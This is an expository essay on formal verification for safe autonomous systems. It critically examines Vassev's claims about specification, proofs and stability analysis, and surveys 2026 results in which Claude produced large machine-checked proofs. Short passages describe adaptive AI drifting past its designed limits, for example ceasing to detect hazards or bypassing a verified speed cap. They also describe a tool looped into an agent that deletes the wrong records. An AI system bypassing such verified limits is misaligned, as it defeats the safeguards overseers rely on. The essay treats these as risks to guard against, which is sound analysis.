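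The second gain comes partly from writing the specification. An engineer can leave "close proximity" vague in English but has to choose a distance, or a formula for one, in a formal specification, and other engineers can then question that choice.

Third, engineers can use a specification to decide which cases to test. If the brakes can be sound or faulty, pedestrians near or far, and the weather good or bad, there are eight combinations, and a program can generate a test for each. Vassev also suggested combining test generation with change-impact analysis, which identifies the parts of the system a change affects, so that engineers can focus their tests on them. But a test generated from a faulty rule has the same fault. For the rule about failed brakes, the test would check that the engine had stopped, and the car would pass while still rolling towards the crossing, so someone has to check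 separately whether it hits anyone.

Vassev sees formal methods as a complement to testing, not a replacement, because engineers can make errors both when they write down safety requirements and when they implement them. Conversely, Fulton and Platzer argue in *Safe AI for CPS* that self-driving cars and drones have become too complex for engineers to make them safe by testing alone. Formal verification reduces the testing burden by ruling out large classes of wrong behaviour at the design stage.

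Vassev goes further and says that applying formal methods "can only add on safety". That is plausible if the formal work is done in addition to all the other work. But on a fixed budget, a team that spends six months formalising requirements has six months less for road tests, and a proof of the wrong property could make it overconfident. MIRI warned in the same essay that verification cannot establish safety if engineers poorly understand what kind of system they want.

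### The 99 per cent figure

Vassev's intuition was that the three gains together might help engineers build a system "with up to 99% safety guarantee", though he said the figure depended on the system's complexity. He gave no data or calculation to support it.

Muehlhauser's own figures clearly meant the chance that a probe completes its mission. If Vassev meant the same thing, one verified probe in a hundred would fail, which would be a good record for deep-space missions. But 99 per cent would be terrible for a car if it applied to each trip, because a fleet of 1,000 cars making two trips a day would have 20 unsafe trips every day. If it applied to each year of operation, a system would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years safely (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). It might instead mean that the system handles 99 per cent of its hazards, in which case the risk would depend on how often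 the remaining hazards occur and how much harm they do.

Vassev's answer also lacks a baseline. Formal methods would have added one percentage point if testing alone had produced a system that was 98 per cent safe, but 29 points if testing had produced one that was 70 per cent safe. Muehlhauser had asked about this difference, the safety that engineers gain in exchange for the extra work. Because Vassev said "up to", a much lower result would also be consistent with his estimate.

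In their 2017 paper, Vassev and Hinchey listed the three gains again in nearly the same words but left out the number. They wrote instead that the gains may help to build a system with "considerably higher safe autonomy", a claim that is easier to defend but even vaguer about the size of the benefit.

### The position papers of 2016 and 2017

Vassev returned to the subject in *Safe artificial intelligence and formal methods (position paper)* (2016). In the abstract, he writes that people already live with AI, for example in search engines that constantly learn to respond faster and more usefully. He expects this AI to grow more powerful and go beyond its inventors' original intentions, and says the paper will present his view of how formal methods can help build safer and more reliable AI.

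In their 2017 paper, Vassev and Hinchey give an example of a system that goes beyond its original purpose, an AI that can improve its own ability to identify hazards. As its criteria change, it might stop detecting certain hazards because it no longer classifies them as hazards. This would undermine the four-stage process, in which engineers list the hazards before the system runs.

Their first safeguard is to set a range within which the system may adapt. Certain properties, such as safety, must always hold, and the system may not adapt in ways that weaken them unless a human changes the range. For the car, engineers might fix a maximum speed near schools that the car could not raise by learning. They could then verify the limit without predicting everything the car might learn, as long as the learning part could not change or bypass it.

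Vassev and Hinchey also expect adaptive systems to be more vulnerable to attack, especially if the attackers know the parameters that control the adaptation. In their example, a system opens a new network port as it adapts, which lets an attacker in. They suggest encrypting the knowledge base as one possible remedy. Hazard analysis would have to cover such cases too, because an attacker can deliberately cause a combination of events that would almost never occur by chance.

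The second safeguard is to introduce autonomy gradually, from none to partial, then controlled, then full, and to begin in less risky domains. Vassev and Hinchey believe that laws will change only once autonomous systems have proved better than human operators. Gradual introduction limits the damage from early mistakes and gives engineers experience they can't get from a specification. That experience is less useful the more the domains differ. The paper's examples of autonomous systems include automatic lawnmowers, but even years without an accident on lawns would be little evidence that a car can safely approach a school crossing on ice.

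## What can be specified and what can be proved

Vassev also told Muehlhauser about the limits of formal methods, both in what engineers can specify and in what they can prove once they have a specification.

### What engineers can put into a formula

According to Vassev, engineers can formalise basically any property that they can measure, quantify or express as a function. For a safety property, they describe the states the system must never enter, then specify behaviour that never leads to them. He considered uncertainty harder to formalise and gave liveness properties as his example. He also thought it difficult, and often impossible, to formalise goals that a system meets only partly. The methods of the time could not formalise ethics, feelings or cultural differences.

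Liveness is a poor example of uncertainty. The Voyager property, that every picture eventually leads to a message, takes one line of temporal logic and contains no probability. A requirement about uncertainty looks more like this:

P(F message sent) ≥ 0.99

This requires the message to go out eventually with a probability of at least 99 per cent. If each attempt to send it fails one time in ten and the spacecraft keeps trying, the message goes out with probability 1, so the spacecraft meets the requirement. But it violates the plain liveness property, because a run in which every attempt fails is still possible.

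Liveness properties have no deadline. A spacecraft that must eventually send a picture meets that requirement even if it takes a thousand years. If engineers require the picture within ten minutes, the requirement becomes a safety property, and a ten-minute test can reveal a violation. In 2017, Vassev and Hinchey still gave liveness as their example of uncertainty.

For goals that a system meets only partly, Vassev mentioned fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. He called it a probabilistic theory, but a degree of truth is not a probability. "Radiation is high" might be true to degree 0.6 because the reading is known exactly and is somewhat above normal. A probability of 0.6 would instead express uncertainty about whether the radiation is above the limit. Vassev objected that the tools for verifying fuzzy controllers run into state explosion. Engineers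 can often avoid fuzzy logic by setting an exact threshold, as with KnowLang's soft goals. For instance, they might require that the MMO shade its instruments unnecessarily on no more than one day in 100.

Feelings and ethics are harder to specify. Vassev said that engineers could not express emotional bias "as a meaningful system state". They could write formulas requiring a hospital robot to keep its voice below 60 decibels and leave the room when asked, but a robot that obeyed both rules could still humiliate a patient. To rule that out, people would first have to agree on what counts as humiliation and how to detect it, and a better logic would not settle those questions. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, define their goal as AI that is provably correct "with respect to mathematically-specified requirements", so such a proof would not cover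 requirements that nobody can yet write down mathematically.

### Deductive and probabilistic guarantees

A deductive guarantee is a proof, from axioms and rules, that a system always has some property. Muehlhauser pointed out that even such a proof leaves room for doubt, since the specification may not capture what people want. He asked whether engineers could also put probabilities into the proof itself.

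Vassev explained probabilistic guarantees in Bayesian terms. Engineers begin with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible values, and update it as evidence comes in. For example, an engineer might start by considering every failure rate equally likely. After 3,000 simulated trips without a failure, the engineer should be about 95 per cent sure that the rate is below one in 1,000. That figure depends on the prior, and it applies to real roads only if the simulated trips resemble real ones.

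Probabilistic model checking works differently, although Vassev's answer does not separate the two. Suppose a model includes a main brake that fails on one trip in 1,000 and a backup brake that independently fails on one trip in 100. We can then prove, without sampling any trips, that the probability of both failing on a trip is one in 100,000. That figure would be wrong for a real car in which one leak can disable both brakes.

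Vassev thought that probabilistic guarantees give less confidence than deductive ones but can cover more complex properties. He said deductive guarantees are possible "only for simple safety properties", because the logics involved are at best semi-decidable and so the search for a complete proof often never ends.

A logic is decidable if a program can determine, for every formula, whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. First-order logic, which can make statements about all or some of the objects in a domain, is only semi-decidable. A program that tries every possible proof in turn will eventually find one if the formula is valid, but may run for ever if it isn't. While the program is running, there is no general way to tell whether it will find a proof. Higher-order logic, which can also make statements about all properties, is not even semi-decidable under its standard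 meaning.

Complex properties can still have usable proofs. A logic is decidable if a single program can settle every formula in it without help, but an engineer needs a proof of only one particular formula. People can guide the search for that proof by suggesting intermediate results, and checking a finished proof always ends because the checker only has to go through its steps.

Large proofs existed well before the interview. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists two from 2005, both written in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. One is a proof of the four-colour theorem, about 60,000 lines long, and the other is the correctness proof for CompCert, a C compiler. The correctness of a compiler is not a simple property, since it covers every program anyone might compile. Klein's proof for a microkernel followed in 2009.

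Vassev's own illustration has a problem unrelated to searches that never end. He said that the proof for the school speed limit might fail because, although the conclusion follows from some premises, others "may eventually lead to resolution refutation". But a resolution prover succeeds by assuming that the conclusion is false and finding a contradiction, called a refutation. In classical logic, extra premises never cancel a conclusion that already follows, though they can contradict one another. If one rule sets a maximum of 20 mph near a school and another sets a minimum of 30 mph on the same road, the prover can derive any conclusion. Engineers therefore need to check that their rules are consistent before they trust a proof.

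The main obstacle to verification in 2014 was the labour it took. The proofs for the CompCert compiler have eight times as many lines as its code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Dafny is a programming language whose verifier finds many proofs automatically, but programmers often have to add hints. A common hint is a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass through a loop. The Dafny team proposed a tool in which a language model suggests the hints.

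Language models now do far more than that. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a formal-methods engineer found that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof includes 29,500 intermediate theorems and runs to 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, whose logic is also undecidable.

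### Making the state space smaller

Abstraction can reduce state explosion, but Vassev warned that it can also make a model too coarse to represent the system. In 2011, Vassev and Hinchey were working on two ways to reduce the graph of an ASSL specification, which affect the guarantee very differently.

One was to hide low-level states inside larger ones. If the resulting smaller graph passes a check, so does the original, but a failure in the smaller graph may be a false alarm. In the Voyager example, engineers might merge all the steps of processing a picture into one state called "processing". Each move between those steps then becomes a loop from that state back to itself. The checker would report that Voyager could repeat this loop forever and never send its message, even though the original path has no loop.

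The guarantee holds only if the smaller graph keeps a counterpart of every path in the original. Engineers could remove the loop to get rid of the false alarm, but might then miss a real fault that makes the processing hang.

The other idea was to give parts of the specification a probability weight and keep only states above a chosen level, such as 0.5. Vassev and Hinchey acknowledged that this makes the result probabilistic. But the unlikely states include collisions and broken instruments, which are the reason for having a self-healing policy.

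Engineers can still get a useful guarantee after dropping states if they know how likely the system is to enter any of them. Suppose they drop 100 states and the spacecraft has a one in 1,000 chance of entering each during its mission. The chance that it enters at least one is then at most 10 per cent. If every path through the remaining states is safe, the mission has at least a 90 per cent chance of being safe. A cut-off of 0.5 for each state does not usefully limit the combined probability of entering the dropped states.

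### The remedies Vassev thought neglected

Muehlhauser asked which important work received too little money and research time. Vassev named "stabilization science", by which he meant the methods control engineers use to determine whether a system returns to normal after a disturbance. They describe the system with an equation of the form

dx/dt = f(x)

where x is a list of numbers such as a spacecraft's tilt and rate of turn. At an operating point x₀, f(x₀) = 0, so the system stays where it is. For a small disturbance u = x − x₀, the equation is approximately

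du/dt = Au

where A is the matrix of the derivatives of f at x₀. The disturbance is made up of parts that change roughly as e^(λt), where each λ is an eigenvalue of A. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, small disturbances die out. If any has a positive real part, some disturbances grow.

Stability at an operating point does not guarantee recovery from large disturbances. For example, the equation dx/dt = −x + x³ has an operating point at 0, which is stable because the only eigenvalue there is −1. From x = 0.5, the rate of change is −0.375 and the system moves back towards 0, but from x = 2, the rate is +6 and x grows without limit. Stability does not imply safety either, since a telescope that points steadily at the Sun is stable but will soon be ruined.

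Vassev hoped that the simplified models would have state spaces small enough for a checker to handle. The plan comes from *Verification of adaptive systems* (2012), by Pullum, Cui and colleagues, including Vassev and Hinchey. Vassev and Hinchey set out the steps again in *Stability Analysis for Adaptive Behavior* (2018). Engineers use stability analysis to divide the system into stable and unstable components, and model-check the stable ones. For the unstable ones, they reduce the state space and run many simulations on powerful computers. They then combine the results through compositional verification, which means checking components separately and working out what follows for the whole system. Monitors detect and correct unstable behaviour while the finished system runs.

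Checking components separately can save a great deal of work. Two elements with 32 states each have 1,024 combined states, but engineers need to check only 64 if they can take the elements one at a time. To combine the results, Vassev proposed four kinds of invariants, conditions that hold at every moment: goal, behaviour, interaction and resource. He did not define them in the interview. In the 2018 paper, behaviour invariants approximate the safe states, and interaction invariants describe how components interact. For the ANTS swarm, an interaction invariant might be that a working craft sends a heartbeat at least every 60 seconds. Engineers could prove this for the worker and then assume it when they check the ruler. A resource invariant might limit the power a craft draws.

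The combined guarantee can be no stronger than its weakest necessary part. If engineers prove the ruler correct but have only simulated the worker, their evidence about the pair is statistical.

The 2012 abstract describes the combination as a complete approach "that has not been used before". Six years later, Vassev and Hinchey reported no system they had verified with it. They still had to automate the stability analysis, develop ways to reduce the state space, and decide how far behaviour could depart from a stable state before it counted as unstable.

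The last of these is a serious difficulty for KnowLang. Its states are either true or false, so it is not obvious how a spacecraft could be slightly out of the state `AtPolarOrbit`. Vassev and Hinchey define goal states and the policies that support them as stable points, without computing any eigenvalues. By that definition, the faulty goal in the MMO's radiation policy would count as stable too. They also treat stable behaviour as deterministic and unstable behaviour as non-deterministic, which is wrong in general, since a pencil balanced on its point is unstable but falls according to deterministic laws.

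Researchers had probably not neglected the subject before Vassev's interview. *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) verified a control method that adapts when an aircraft flies in adverse conditions. Tiwari wrote the assumptions and guarantees as templates with blanks, then used a program to check whether the blanks could be filled so that the guarantee held in every case. Adler, Schaefer and colleagues had also worked on verifying adaptation in *From Model-Based Design to Formal Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems*.

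Others have since taken up parts of the plan. In *Compositional Verification of Self-Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, Borda, Pasquale and colleagues propose a language for modelling adaptive systems in separate modules. In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to functions such as adaptive cruise control. Eslami and Yu (2026) study how a control loop's stability changes when an AI makes decisions inside it. This matters for Vassev's systems because software that switches between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each is stable by itself.

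Vassev also wanted more work on test generation and parallel simulation. For ASSL's test generator, Vassev and Hinchey planned to supply each policy path with inputs and replacement pieces of specification that force the policy to run. Parallel computing only slightly increases the size of the system that can be searched exhaustively. A thousand machines could cut the 36-year search of ten ASSL elements to about 13 days, but with two more elements the same machines would need about 37 years.

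### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Vassev asked for fully automated deductive verification, which he expected to rest on decidable logics. By 2026, engineers had come close to this with undecidable logics instead, by having an AI propose a proof and a small, reliable program check it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

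Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest software result of this kind so far. With the formal-methods company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

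EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about small test programs that each pass an input to a library. Claude proved that, for inputs under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash or a memory-safety error. The proofs apply to the compiled code in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Testing could not cover all these inputs, since an input of just 1,000 bytes can take about 10^2408 different values.

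Anthropic contrasts this with the 20 person-years that Klein's team spent verifying the seL4 microkernel. That is far less effort, but the two proofs establish different things. Klein's team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. The no-crash property is weaker, because an image library could satisfy it by returning a blank picture for every file.

The engineers could also work on as many as 123 libraries partly because nearly every program should avoid crashing, so much the same requirement applied to each. No ready-made requirement exists for protecting a spacecraft from radiation or for driving past a school. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from the proof to the specification, and Vassev's own faulty examples support this.

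### Neural networks and guaranteed safe AI

The libraries are ordinary code, in which each instruction has a defined meaning, whereas a neural network's weights are unreadable. Hatfield-Dodds argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a model with a few billion parameters was far too large for verification tools. He added that the common simplification of treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would make the conclusions irrelevant.

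Besides size, another difficulty is specifying what the network should recognise. Engineers can write a formula for "changing any pixel by less than 1 per cent does not change the network's answer", but not one over pixels for "there is a pedestrian in this picture". A network could satisfy the first formula and still miss the pedestrian every time.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI safety needs this approach and that the main alternatives are inadequate.

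Engineers can sometimes use such a scheme without understanding the weights. A neural network could propose a speed for a car, and a small verified program could reject any speed at which the car cannot stop in time. But if another neural network measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, the proof depends on the accuracy of those measurements.

Hatfield-Dodds objected that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem rather than solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He wanted researchers to study the threats directly instead. His main example was a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines that make DNA should require a proof that their products are safe for humans. He said that biologists did not know what much of human genetic material does, and that a proof would also need quantum chemistry. He estimated that acquiring the missing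 knowledge would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares guaranteed safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to estimate what loads a bridge can bear. Those models are useful but don't prove safety, and proponents of guaranteed safe AI promise much more. The comparison also supports the proposal where engineers know the physics well and can measure the error in their models, as they can for a car's brakes, but it gives little support to a proof about new DNA.

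The results of 2026 weaken the objection that proofs take too much work, at least for ordinary software. They don't resolve the objection about the world model. Claude's proofs needed a model of a processor and an operating system, both of which people designed and documented. Nobody has a comparable description of the human body or a city street.

Hatfield-Dodds considered a third proposal, using AI to write formally verified software instead of building generally capable AI. He broadly liked the software but did not think it could replace work on AI safety. Machine learning would still outperform explicit programs at many tasks, so people would keep using it. And someone could turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. Verified libraries would make such an agent less likely to crash, but it could still use a database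 library proved free of memory errors to delete the wrong records.
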